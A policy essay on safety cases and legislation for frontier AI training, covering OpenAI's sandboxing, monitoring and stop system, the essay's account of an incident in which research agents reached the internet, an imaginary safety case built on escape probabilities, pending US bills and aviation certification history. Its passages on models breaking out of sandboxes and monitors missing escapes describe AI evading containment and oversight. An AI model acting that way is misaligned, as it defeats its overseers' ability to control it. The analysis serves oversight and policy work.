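During research, OpenAI relies mainly on containment and monitoring, because it thinks nobody can yet count on a model's good intentions alone to prevent harm. It now considers training without an internet connection the responsible way to train a frontier model. It puts a sandbox inside a virtual machine (a simulated computer that keeps the work separate from the real computer) and surrounds the whole cluster with a network barrier. It also has groups of its strongest models try to break out. If a monitor detects that a model has reached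 the internet, the system pages the security team and stops the work automatically.

A central system called Control Room can stop any research workload. The model stops producing output within 35 seconds of the order. This delay comes from checking permissions, and OpenAI is trying to reduce it to zero. The stop takes effect in the infrastructure that runs the models, so it works even if a researcher forgot to build an off switch into an experiment. Output from frontier models in research also stops if Control Room fails.

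This is a good example of a performance rule that a law could fix in advance, because an inspector can give the order and time the response, whatever the model is capable of. But the timing starts only when somebody decides to stop. In September that decision took two and a half hours, and in June the staff on call decided not to stop. The automatic stop for internet access matters more because it doesn't depend on anyone's decision, though it works only for events that a developer has thought of and can detect.

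Once OpenAI's staff begin using a model for ordinary work, the model can reach the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code. OpenAI calls this a large change in risk. Before this change, staff test how the model behaves and how easily they can monitor it, partly by replaying records of real programming work. Afterwards, the company relies on the model's own behaviour, classifiers that block dangerous requests and continued monitoring instead of containment. A safety case for training therefore applies only until training ends, and the company needs a new argument for the next stage.

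### A safety case for one run

An imaginary developer wants to continue an RL run for another four weeks. The model practises programming and computer security in 20,000 environments. The developer's top claim is that the next four weeks of training are very unlikely to harm anyone outside the company, as long as the run stays in the same cluster and the model gets no new tools. Four sub-claims support this claim.

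| Sub-claim | Evidence | Finding that would void it |
|---|---|---|
| The model cannot reach anything outside the cluster | The company's strongest models spent two weeks trying to break out and failed | Any confirmed contact with an outside system |
| If it tries, staff can stop it before it does harm | The monitors caught all 300 attempts that staff staged; in drills, output stopped within 35 seconds | A real attempt that the monitors missed, or reasoning that they can no longer follow |
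| Training does not reward the model for breaking rules | Reviewers checked 1,000 environments at random and repaired those where a model could cheat | Rule-breaking that rises at two checks in a row |
| Nobody uses the model outside the run | Records of access that staff cannot alter | The model turns up as a grader in another project |

Catching all 300 staged attempts is decent evidence that the monitor misses no more than about 1% of similar attempts, because a monitor that misses 1% would catch 300 in a row only about 5% of the time (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05). It is much weaker evidence that the monitor would catch attempts using methods the staff did not think of.

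The developer also can't simply multiply the failure rates of two safeguards, because the failures may not be independent. A model that is clever enough to break out may also be good at hiding. Suppose the model has a 2% chance of breaking out and the monitors miss 1% of attempts. If the two failures are independent, the chance of an unnoticed escape is 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.0002, or one in 5,000. If the monitors would miss every escape that succeeded, the chance is the full 2%, or one in 50. The estimate can therefore change a hundredfold depending on an assumption that is very hard to test.

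OpenAI could have filled in the first row convincingly last spring, because it had tested its sandbox before the breach. On 26 May an agent reached the internet, which invalidated the claim in that row. If the safety case had listed "any contact with an outside system" as grounds for a pause, the team that noticed would have known the event was serious. A list of findings that justify a pause might be the most useful page of a safety case, provided that the people monitoring the run have read it.

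*Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* (Long, 2026) explains that any safety case starts by drawing a boundary around the system it covers. If the boundary is too small, the case misses some risks. A developer who drew it around each agent's sandbox could have argued that every agent was safe by itself, but would have left out the shared system through which the agents found each other. Long, a doctoral student who works among safety engineers at York, adds that engineers usually consider a system under its intended conditions and use, leaving deliberate attacks aside. An agent that searches its own sandbox for weaknesses doesn't fit this approach. Long doubts that the established methods will work for very capable AI until researchers solve some basic scientific problems about how such systems behave.

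### From reactors and oil rigs to AI

Britain developed safety cases for nuclear power after a fire at the Windscale reactor in 1957. They spread to the offshore oil industry after explosions on the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea killed 167 people in 1988. Until then, inspectors had mostly checked platforms against detailed rules. Lord Cullen's public inquiry recommended instead requiring each operator to show the regulator that it had found and controlled the major hazards of its own platform, and 1992 regulations made this compulsory.

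The change suited platforms because they differed from each other and each operator knew its own best. AI models also differ from each other, and each developer knows its own best. But platform operators could draw on decades of experience with how gas leaks and how steel behaves in a fire, and AI developers have no comparable experience with models that are still in training. OpenAI concedes that safety cases for AI will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings its own complications.

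Two papers from 2024 did much to bring safety cases to frontier AI. One of them, *Safety Cases* by Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, sorts the possible arguments into four kinds. A developer can argue that its model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would prevent one, that the model is trustworthy even though it could cause one, or that credible AI advisers have judged it safe. The first argument gets harder to make as models improve, and after the summer of 2026 OpenAI could hardly make it about cyberattacks. OpenAI now relies almost entirely on control during research, and much more on trustworthiness after release.

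In the other paper, Buhl and colleagues set out what a safety case for AI has to contain. They urged governments to support research on safety cases, help outside reviewers establish themselves and consider using safety cases to judge whether developers comply with future regulation. Both papers were mainly about deployment, whereas OpenAI's guidelines apply safety cases to a model that changes every day, so the evidence starts to go out of date as soon as the developer collects it.

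### Can a dissent report keep the argument honest?

Critics have long complained that people who write safety cases have to argue for a conclusion they already want. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in a 2011 paper on safety cases in regulation that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to find evidence for that and overlook the rest. She preferred the older engineering habit of assuming that the system is dangerous and trying to work out how it could kill somebody.

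The best-known example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. On 2 September 2006, one caught fire in the air just after refuelling, and all 14 people on board died, as Human Factors 101's *Ten questions on organisational failures* (2016) recounts. The aircraft had a safety case, completed not long before. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review of 2009 found that the safety case had missed the danger, largely because the people who wrote it assumed that an aircraft that had flown successfully for decades must be safe, and that they had treated the work as paperwork. Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case could have prevented the loss, and suggested calling safety cases "risk cases" to remind the people writing them what to look for.

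OpenAI's dissent report is a sensible response to Leveson's objection, because it makes somebody look for the evidence that the authors had reason to miss. The dissenter also has to estimate the risk. Senior reviewers will find an estimate harder to dismiss than a list of complaints, because they will see two numbers and have to ask why they differ. If the training team puts the chance of an escape at one in 5,000 and the dissenter puts it at one in 50, the reviewers will soon be discussing the assumption of independence.

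The dissenter and everyone with a veto work for the company that wants to train the model, and at least one of the people with a veto is responsible for research. A dissenter who has three days and no access to the monitors' output will write a short report with no serious objections. The Nimrod's safety case also had an independent adviser, whose review was lax. The first question Human Factors 101 draws from the disaster is whether an organisation can understand and challenge the work of its contractors and advisers.

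A law could reduce the problem by guaranteeing the dissenter a minimum amount of time, full access to the run and protection from dismissal. It could also require that an outside body choose the dissenter and that the regulator receive the dissenter's report with the safety case. Such rules can't make anyone take the report seriously, though, and Haddon-Cave subtitled his review "A failure of leadership, culture and priorities".

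David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned in October 2026 with a similar complaint. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) reports that he blames the company's culture rather than a missing rule. He argues that rushing from launch to launch leaves too little room for care, and that AI developers need the rigour of a nuclear plant. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

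### The dismissed safety staff

The same month, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just dismissed wrote to the company's oversight bodies. All three had worked on matters that OpenAI's guidelines depend on. Jasmine Wang had co-led the safety case programme, Tomek Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the breach investigation, and Mikita Balesni had studied misalignment and monitoring. Their letter, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, argues that the dismissals had made their former colleagues afraid to raise concerns or work closely with outside experts.

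They deny leaking information to the press about new AI designs that would be harder to monitor. Korbak and Balesni say their contacts with outside organisations were part of their jobs, and that the company was still writing its rules for such work at the time. Wang says she had asked the company to remove her access to an executive's account before she accidentally opened a sensitive email in it, and that she reported the mistake within minutes. The letter gives only the researchers' side, not OpenAI's reasons for the dismissals, so readers can't tell from it whether the dismissals were justified.

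Its argument about safety doesn't depend on that. A dissent report is useful only if its writer can criticise a senior colleague's project without fearing the consequences, and auditors usually learn from employees where to look. If staff don't know which conversations could get them fired, the careful ones will have fewer conversations. Korbak and colleagues therefore asked OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. They also asked it to keep chief executive Sam Altman's 12 September promise to give independent evaluators continuing access like that of an employee.

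They also warn that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, and ask companies to stop making changes that would worsen the problem for as long as safety depends on monitoring. Korbak had been investigating why OpenAI's Astra models had become harder to monitor. In the imaginary safety case above, the second sub-claim would no longer hold if the monitors couldn't follow the model's reasoning, and the developer would have to pause the run even if the model had done nothing wrong.

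## The proposals of late 2026

By the first week of December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three serious bills on frontier AI. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws such as California's SB 53. The bills differ mainly in who decides what counts as safe and how early they decide it.

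| Bill | Who decides what is safe | Who tests the model | Main check on the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | The government, by setting standards | Government evaluators inside the company | Tests before internal use and before release; limits on growth during development |
| MONITOR Act | The regulator, by approving models | Independent organisations | Approval before release |
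| FRONTIER Act (revised) | No binding federal standard | Independent organisations | Government power to block dangerous models |

### A limit on growth

The SAFE AI Act has two Democratic sponsors, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, and one Republican, Celeste Maloy. They published an outline on 19 November and a discussion draft on 2 December. The Act would require companies to have safety frameworks and report incidents, with civil penalties for violations, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). California already requires much of this, but the Act would also require models to meet safety standards written by the government.

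Its most unusual power is over development itself. CAISI, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, could make a company set limits on how fast its models' capabilities grow, or on the resources it puts into developing them, and then enforce those limits. CAISI could also require a specified level of "meaningful human oversight", which Hashim and colleagues read as a power to ban fully automated AI research.

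A limit on inputs would be much easier to enforce. If CAISI let a company at most double its computation each year, an inspector could check the data centre's records. But if algorithms kept improving 2.8-fold a year, as Anthropic estimated they did from 2018 to 2024, a company that doubled its computation would increase its effective computation 5.6-fold each year.

A limit on capabilities would cover both, but CAISI would need a scale that could show, for example, that one model is 40% more capable than another. Companies would have a reason to score badly on that scale, or at least not to look hard for everything their models could do. One objection is that "growth in capabilities" is too vague for a company to plan around. The sponsors answer that the law has to adapt as the technology changes. Letting CAISI set the number means the sponsors don't have to predict the right one, but a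 developer reading the statute would still not know what limit to expect.

SAFE would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Under such a rule, Hugging Face could presumably have claimed its losses from OpenAI. Liability requires little foresight from legislators, because a court assesses the harm after it happens. But it does little good if the harm is too large for any company to pay for.

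The Commerce Secretary would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt models, but most other measures would not take effect for 18 months.

### Approval, or outside verification

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. The bill would create an approval regime for releasing advanced models. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. That makes the bill less radical than it sounds, and there is a good argument for putting such a practice into law. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026), by a lawyer at the Institute for Law & AI, treats improvised federal action without due process as a reason for Congress to legislate.

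Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three. She and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the first version on 23 July, seven weeks after a discussion draft. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, calls this fast for Congress. The first version would have overridden state laws on frontier AI. The revised bill would not, and Obernolte has not formally joined it, though Trahan says they are still talking.

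The July version of the FRONTIER Act covered a company as soon as it started training a model that would use more than 10^26 operations (Office of Rep. Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026). Heavier duties depended on how much the company and its affiliates had spent on developing AI over the previous 36 months. SB 53 bases heavier duties on revenue instead, so they don't apply to a well-funded start-up that has nothing to sell yet. The July version also allowed the government's emergency orders to cover development and internal use.

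### Models that nobody plans to release

The Hugging Face breach is a useful test for these bills. A rule requiring approval before release would not have covered OpenAI's research model, because the company never meant to release it.

SAFE's tests would come earlier, before internal deployment. But OpenAI's agents broke out during an evaluation, with some of their usual safeguards switched off. If "internal deployment" means staff using a model for ordinary work, the breach happened before any government test would have been due. If it includes evaluations, the law would require a government test before the evaluation could begin. A government evaluator who checked the model for cyberattack skills in the same insecure sandbox might have caused the same incident.

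A law therefore needs separate containment duties that apply throughout training and testing. Soon after the breach, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a cosponsor of the July bill, wanted to add containment language and get the bill through committee in September, as Kelley (2026) reports in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*. Containment duties require less foresight than a capability threshold, because a sandbox either has a route to the internet or doesn't.

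Emergency powers are a poor substitute because the government can stop only what it knows about, and even OpenAI was slow to link its agents to the intrusion.

### Who should do the testing?

MONITOR and FRONTIER would both have private organisations test the models. Supporters argue that a market of competing verifiers can keep up with AI better than fixed rules can. The White House has already given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors, so such a market may exist before Congress votes on either proposal.

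The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) critiques an earlier framework that required assessments before release. It argues that a private market for these assessments may be unnecessary. Because there are only about five frontier developers, government testers might be both faster and more independent than a new private industry. But the paper also argues that a check before release is only as strong as CAISI's capacity to carry it out.

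Suppose five companies each finish four frontier models a year and a government team needs six weeks to test one. Testing them all would take 120 team-weeks a year, which three teams could cover. But if all five companies finish a model in the same month, two of them will wait six weeks for testing to start. The leading American companies are rarely more than a few months ahead of one another, so they would complain about the wait and press the testers to hurry.

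More teams would solve that problem and would cost little compared with training a frontier model. Hiring them would probably be harder than funding them, because the people who can test these models can also work for the companies that make them. Schiff, who called in September for truly independent monitors inside AI companies, described himself as "far from an expert" in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026). Most legislators aren't experts either, which is one reason to leave the tests to an agency.

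### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been showing to a few congressional offices. Under the draft, the government could block a model's release or use only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

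These figures resemble those in SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. But the figures in SB 53 determine which risks a company must plan for, while those in Anthropic's draft limited what the government could stop.

Evaluators would have registered with the Commerce Department and could have charged the companies they assessed, as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have had 72 hours after finishing the assessment to report it. To block the model, Commerce would then have had to petition a federal court, which would have decided every question without deferring to Commerce or the evaluators. If the assessment took four weeks, this process would have been very slow for an imminent risk.

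Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, collects the main criticisms. Evaluators could certify themselves, so Bullock expects them to compete to offer the cheapest and "least bothersome" audits. Nathan Calvin, who had worked on SB 1047 and is now at the advocacy group Encode, noticed that the draft told the court to consider how blocking a model would harm the developer, its users and the public, but not the harm from not blocking it. The draft would also have overridden state laws on frontier AI without letting Commerce set standards for evaluators or for safe models, so only Congress could have strengthened the rules.

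That last criticism is the most serious. A legislature that doubts it can predict what rules will be needed can let an agency fill in the details, or leave the states free to try different rules. Anthropic's draft would have done neither, although the company had needed to revise its own safety policy eight times in three years.

Hashim does credit the draft with good security provisions, and he thinks its ways of handling failed containment and automated AI research improve on FRONTIER. These are the parts most relevant to a training run.

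Anthropic replied that the draft put proposals it had been making publicly since June into legislative language. Anthony Cimino, who leads its federal affairs team, conceded that the language on state laws was "not precise enough", and *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company promised to revise it. Cimino also said the draft left out some things Anthropic wanted, partly because its ideas on slowing development were so new that the company was still working out whether they could become policy language. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, accepted that a company doesn't circulate its ideal law, but thought the draft showed that Anthropic would settle for very little.

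A better defence of the court procedure is that an agency that can stop a company's main product for vague reasons can also use that power to punish a company it dislikes. Hashim thinks Anthropic wrote the draft to protect itself after the executive branch had targeted it. Requiring a judge is a reasonable protection against such abuse, but the draft could also have told the court to weigh the danger of doing nothing.

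By contrast, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, argued that the draft would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). The draft treated models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP as frontier models. Such a training run costs $10 million at 10^18 FLOP per dollar, the price at which SB 1047's two thresholds coincided, and many start-ups can afford that. They would then also have to pay to comply with rules that Anthropic had written and could easily afford to follow. Thresholds based on spending, like those in the July version of FRONTIER, largely address this objection.

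### Amodei's five principles

Six weeks after the leak, Anthropic's chief executive asked for much stronger legislation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators based inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and a way of pacing the frontier as a whole. The rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier (Parekh, 2026, *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*).

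Several of the principles apply during training. A company would have to assess a model's risks when it started training the model and when it started using the model internally. Government agencies, or third parties they license, would test frontier models, and the government could block a training run as well as a release. Parekh thinks this comes close to a licence to train, because an agency could stop a run even if no risk was imminent. Anthropic's draft had required an imminent risk. Amodei also wants federal law to leave the states mostly free to go further, whereas the draft would have overridden their laws.

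In September, Amodei had suggested two ways of pacing frontier AI development. One was to limit the computation that companies use for research into new capabilities. The other, which he now prefers, is to block models that reach a capability threshold without matching safety and security. Blocking these models rewards a company for making its models safer, whereas a limit on computation slows careful and careless companies equally. But this approach relies on thresholds, and Anthropic found its own threshold for automated research difficult to apply. Putting an agency in charge would remove the company's conflict of interest but would not make the threshold easier to measure.

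Under the speed limit, a simpler proposal, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to help build the next one. The aim is to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which each model immediately starts improving its successor and people have no time to study it. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that this wait could grow longer. During the wait, Anthropic's staff may still use the model for safety and security work.

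If a company finishes a new model every 120 days, a 14-day wait leaves 106 days, or 88% of the time, in which that model can help build the next one. A 90-day wait leaves 30 days, or 25%. Reece (2026) argues in *Today's AI safety posts* that even two weeks would prevent a runaway loop in which nobody reviews anything. But two weeks would hardly slow a company down.

A legislature could write a waiting period into law today, because an inspector can check compliance using a calendar and the records of who used the model. Anthropic counts its 14 days from the end of training, so a law that did the same would have to define when training ends. Otherwise a company could use an almost finished model to help develop its successor before the waiting period began. The law would also have to distinguish safety research from capabilities research, even though a better training environment may serve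 both.

A waiting period for the most capable models would mostly burden the leading companies and give their competitors time to catch up. This weighs against the common criticism that incumbents want regulation because it burdens their rivals. Amodei has also accepted delays at Anthropic before being required to. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic delayed training. According to Parekh, the company moved pretraining of its next model from November to January at the earliest, and paused general releases of new frontier models until its classifiers for misuse improve. Amodei calls these steps experiments, so Anthropic can end them at any time.

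Amodei still opposes a general pause. He argues that it is infeasible, that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, and that companies can build it safely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts his optimism about AI more than he argues for it. The complaint is fair, but the case for these five principles doesn't depend on that optimism. Someone who thinks advanced AI is very dangerous has even more reason to want a government that can stop a training run.

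### OpenAI's moving limit

Hours after Amodei's essay appeared, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published *People must remain in control of the future*. In a passage that Reece quotes, they called for "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". They argue that a system vastly beyond human understanding may also be beyond human control, even if its developers have aligned it perfectly. The limits could rise as confidence in safety techniques grows and as people become more capable.

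In Reece's comparison of the two proposals, Amodei worries mainly about how fast AI advances, and Altman and Brockman about how far ahead of people it gets. Models could eventually reach any level of capability under a speed limit alone, and could reach the ceiling at any speed if that were the only limit.

Altman and Brockman do not define the first limit, and a legislature would probably struggle to define it. A model may be far better than any person at finding software flaws and worse than most at managing a long project, so whether it is "smarter than people" depends on how much each skill counts. The limit would also be very different depending on whether the model is compared with the best individual expert, a large team, or a team that uses AI to check AI. The proposal also has no enforcer. Parekh notes that it includes no role for government and no waiting period, although OpenAI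 has asked governments elsewhere to enact safety requirements.

A more practical version would measure how well developers can control their models instead of how intelligent the models are. A regulator could bar a developer from training a more capable model until its staff can follow the current model's reasoning and catch planted attempts to break the rules. This would address much of what worries Altman and Brockman without requiring a definition of superintelligence.

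### Approval before the run

Haydn Belfield's 2024 proposal would at first only require developers to submit a risk assessment to the government before starting a very large training run. Later, governments might also require approval. This order makes sense because officials will be much better at spotting a bad assessment once they have read 20 of them.

The catch-22 that opponents raised against SB 1047 is more serious here, because a regulator that must approve training runs could refuse them outright. If approval required proof that the finished model would be harmless, the regulator would have to refuse nearly every frontier run or accept guesses.

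Approval could instead depend on what an inspector can check before a run starts, namely whether a team of experts has failed to break out of the sandbox, whether staff can stop the run on command and whether the weights are well protected. The forecast of capabilities could then become a condition of approval. If the developer predicts that its model will solve 12 of 40 hacking tasks, the approval might lapse once the model solves 18, and the developer would have to apply again with stronger safeguards. Forecasting too low would delay the developer, so it would have a reason to forecast carefully, but also a reason to forecast high. The regulator could respond by requiring stronger safeguards for higher forecasts.

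Delaying a training run is expensive if the computing cluster sits idle. A cluster that costs $2 billion and lasts four years costs about $1.4 million a day, so leaving it idle for a month would waste about $41 million. But companies reserve computing power for large runs well in advance and can use it for other work in the meantime, so requiring them to file their plans two months before a run would seldom leave a cluster idle.

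### Licensing and the Constitution

In the United States, opponents of licensing also have a constitutional argument. Under the First Amendment, courts are very suspicious of rules that require official permission before publishing. In the 1990s the government required a licence to export encryption software, and posting the source code online counted as export. The mathematician Daniel Bernstein sued, and in *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999) a panel of appeals judges held that source code was a form of expression and that the licensing scheme was an unlawful restraint on it. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government loosened its rules before the rehearing, so the ruling is not binding.

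Model weights have a weaker claim to protection as speech than source code, which programmers write partly for each other to read. Nobody writes weights by hand or reads them to learn what their author thinks. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), an appeals court accepted that code can be speech but let the government regulate what it does when run. A licence concerned with cyberattacks or pathogens fits that reasoning fairly well. The government's riskiest case would be against a developer who wanted to publish weights for anyone to download.

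Approval before training may therefore be easier to defend than approval before release, even though it interferes more with the company. Training is an industrial process in a data centre, and the company has not yet published anything. The government could not rely completely on this distinction, because the Supreme Court has also protected the means of producing speech. In *Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983), it struck down a special tax on paper and ink that fell mainly on a few large newspapers.

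Even if a court treated releasing a model as speech, a licence could survive with the right procedure. *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) concerned a state board that had to approve films before cinemas showed them. The Supreme Court required a quick decision and prompt review by a judge, and put the burden of proof on the censor. Anthropic's draft would have met the burden-of-proof requirement by making the government argue its case in court. Similarly, an approval regime could treat a model as approved unless the regulator objected within, say, 30 days and then defended its objection before a judge.

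Vague definitions cause a separate legal problem. Congress may let an agency write detailed rules if it gives that agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and the Supreme Court declined to tighten that test in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). But since *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute. If Congress limited growth in "capabilities" without defining the word or expressly telling CAISI to define it, a judge would decide what it meant, possibly years after the models in question had become obsolete.

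## Aircraft certification: rules built from accidents

Makers of commercial aircraft have needed the American government's approval for new designs for almost a century. Under the Air Commerce Act of 1926, the Commerce Department began licensing pilots, certifying aircraft and investigating accidents. The three AI bills before Congress would put their regulator in the same department. In March 1927 the department issued its first type certificate, the approval of a design, to the Buhl Airster, an open-cockpit biplane. Officials wrote rules for the aircraft of the day and could not have written sensible ones for a pressurised jet. Their successors kept rewriting the rules as new designs flew and some of them crashed.

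The rules on aircraft batteries grew out of failures in service. In 1965 the agency that is now the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) moved its requirements for large airliners into a new code, called part 25, and barely changed the wording on batteries. Then more small planes used nickel-cadmium batteries, and more batteries failed or caught fire. In 1977 and 1978 the agency added rules for nickel-cadmium batteries on large airliners too, as the FAA's *Special Conditions* (2007) recounts.

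### The Comet

The de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, entered service with the British airline BOAC in May 1952. It flew much higher than earlier airliners, so the air pressure in the cabin stretched the fuselage on every flight, and the metal relaxed on the way down. Repeated stretching makes tiny cracks grow, a process called metal fatigue.

On 10 January 1954 a Comet broke up near Elba, killing all 35 people on board. BOAC stopped flying its Comets. Investigators couldn't find the cause, but the airline resumed flights on 23 March after some modifications to the aircraft. On 8 April another Comet broke up south of Naples, killing 21 people, and the British government withdrew the aircraft's certificate.

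Investigators at the Royal Aircraft Establishment in Farnborough then put a whole Comet in a tank and pumped water in and out of the cabin to imitate repeated flights. The cabin burst after about 3,000 flights, including those the aircraft had made before the test. The two Comets lost in 1954 had made about 1,300 and 900 flights.

De Havilland had tested for fatigue too, and its test section had lasted about 16,000 simulated flights. But the company had first used the same section for a strength test at well above normal pressure. The overload had slightly stretched the metal where cracks start, which made it more resistant to fatigue than the metal in the passenger aircraft.

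In 1956 American regulators changed their fatigue rule to let makers build a "fail-safe" structure, which would hold together after any one main part had broken, instead of showing that the structure would last. Fail-safe design works even if the maker is wrong about when a part will crack, but it doesn't help if nobody finds the broken part. In 1977 a Boeing 707 freighter lost half of its tailplane near Lusaka because a crack had spread unnoticed through a structure that was supposed to be fail-safe. From 1978 the FAA required makers of new designs to work out how fast cracks would grow and how often airlines had to look for them.

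### One in a billion

By the 1960s airliners also depended on many more systems, such as powered controls and automatic landing equipment, and regulators wanted to say how reliable these had to be. They settled on a target that designers still use. Each failure condition that could destroy the aircraft, such as the loss of all hydraulic power, should occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) traces this figure to the British standard for Concorde, which regulators derived in three steps:

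1. Severe accidents from all causes happened about once per million flight hours, a rate of 10^-6 per hour.
2. Aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them, so the allowance for all systems together was 10^-6 × 0.1 = 10^-7 per hour.
3. Adding up every hazard on an aircraft was impractical, so the regulators assumed that there were at most 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share: 10^-7 ÷ 100 = 10^-9 per hour.

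The British regulators only "roughly estimated" that systems caused a tenth of accidents, and they chose the figure of a hundred catastrophic failure conditions for convenience. Vertical's *Understanding aircraft system safety assessments* gives a different starting point, about four accidents per million hours in the 1970s. By its account, systems caused about four accidents per 10 million hours, and regulators set a target of one per 10 million because they wanted an improvement. The target has lasted because airliners designed to meet it, along with the FAA's other requirements, have been acceptably safe in service.

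Regulators needed a long accident record to set even a rough target. Ten accidents are enough to estimate a rate to within about a third (√10 ÷ 10 ≈ 0.32). If aircraft systems cause a tenth of all accidents, regulators would need a record of about 100 accidents to find ten caused by systems. At one accident per million flight hours, that takes 100 million flight hours. Nobody has a comparable record for frontier AI models, and it isn't obvious what unit would replace the flight hour.

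The target is strictest for the worst failures:

| Severity | Typical effect | Allowed rate per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | About 10^-3 |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | About 10^-5 |
| Hazardous | A few serious or fatal injuries | About 10^-7 |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 10^-9, and never from a single failure |

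No maker can test a part for a billion hours, which is about 114,000 years. Engineers instead calculate how often several failures would coincide. Suppose an aircraft can fly on either of two hydraulic systems, and each fails at a rate of 3 × 10^-5 per hour. Multiplying the two rates gives a 9 × 10^-10 chance that both fail in the same hour, just below the target. As with the sandbox and monitors in the imaginary safety case above, this calculation is valid only if the failures are independent.

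This is why the FAA also forbids designs in which a single failure could cause a catastrophe, with rare exceptions, however unlikely the maker thinks that failure is. It treats several failures as one if the maker can't show that they are independent. Unlike the billion-hour target, this rule doesn't require accident statistics. A legislature could write a similar rule for AI training now, for example that no single safeguard's failure may let a model reach the internet.

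The binding regulation requires only that catastrophic failures be "extremely improbable". Since 1982, the FAA has put the number in guidance instead, and a maker may depart from that guidance if it can show compliance another way. Meeting the number is not enough if experience shows that the failure happens anyway.

The FAA uses prescriptive rules instead of probabilities where it can't measure the result. For example, it requires particular design features or reliability tests for escape equipment, because evacuations differ so much that it couldn't define suitable scenarios for calculating the risk from faulty equipment.

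### A rule for one aircraft

Under section 21.16 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), if the FAA finds its standards inadequate for an aircraft because a feature is "novel or unusual", it writes special conditions for that aircraft. These conditions must provide the same level of safety as the existing rules. The FAA works on them with the maker, publishes a draft for comment, and certifies the design only after the maker has met them. They also apply to later variants with the same feature.

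This procedure addresses the problem of writing rules in advance. The regulation sets the level of safety and who must write the missing rule, but leaves the rule's content until there is an actual design to discuss. Special conditions can also become general rules. For years the FAA used them to cover new kinds of electronic flight controls, and in 2024 it added standards for such systems to part 25, partly so that it would need fewer special conditions.

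However, "as safe as before" is a usable standard only if an older design has an established safety level. The FAA had decades of experience with older batteries when Boeing asked to use lithium-ion ones. A regulator writing special conditions for the first model able to automate AI research would have no such older model to compare it with.

### The 787's batteries

In September 2004 Boeing told the FAA that its new 787 would use lithium-ion batteries. The FAA knew that phone and electric vehicle makers had had safety problems with them. It also knew that these batteries were much more prone than older types to thermal runaway, in which a cell heats itself faster and faster until it releases hot gas or catches fire.

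The FAA adopted nine special conditions in September 2007, three years after Boeing's notice. An average European standard takes about twice as long. The second condition required a design that ruled out self-sustaining, uncontrolled rises in temperature or pressure. The pilots' union wanted the FAA to require equipment for putting out a battery fire in flight. The FAA replied that it had designed the conditions to prevent such fires, and made no changes.

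The FAA had therefore identified the danger more than five years before the batteries failed. Boeing and the FAA went wrong in how they decided that the design met the rule.

Boeing's analysis found that a battery could catch fire only if it was overcharged. To assess the effect of a short circuit inside a cell, Boeing relied on a single test in 2006 by GS Yuasa, the battery's Japanese manufacturer. Engineers drove a nail through one cell of a prototype. The cell smoked but did not set off its neighbours. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air accidents, found in *Auxiliary Power Unit Battery Fire* (2014) that the test had not used the final design, the battery's maximum operating temperature or the electrical grounding it would have on the aircraft. When the NTSB repeated the test at the maximum temperature, thermal runaway spread to every cell.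 De Havilland had made a similar mistake with the Comet's test section.

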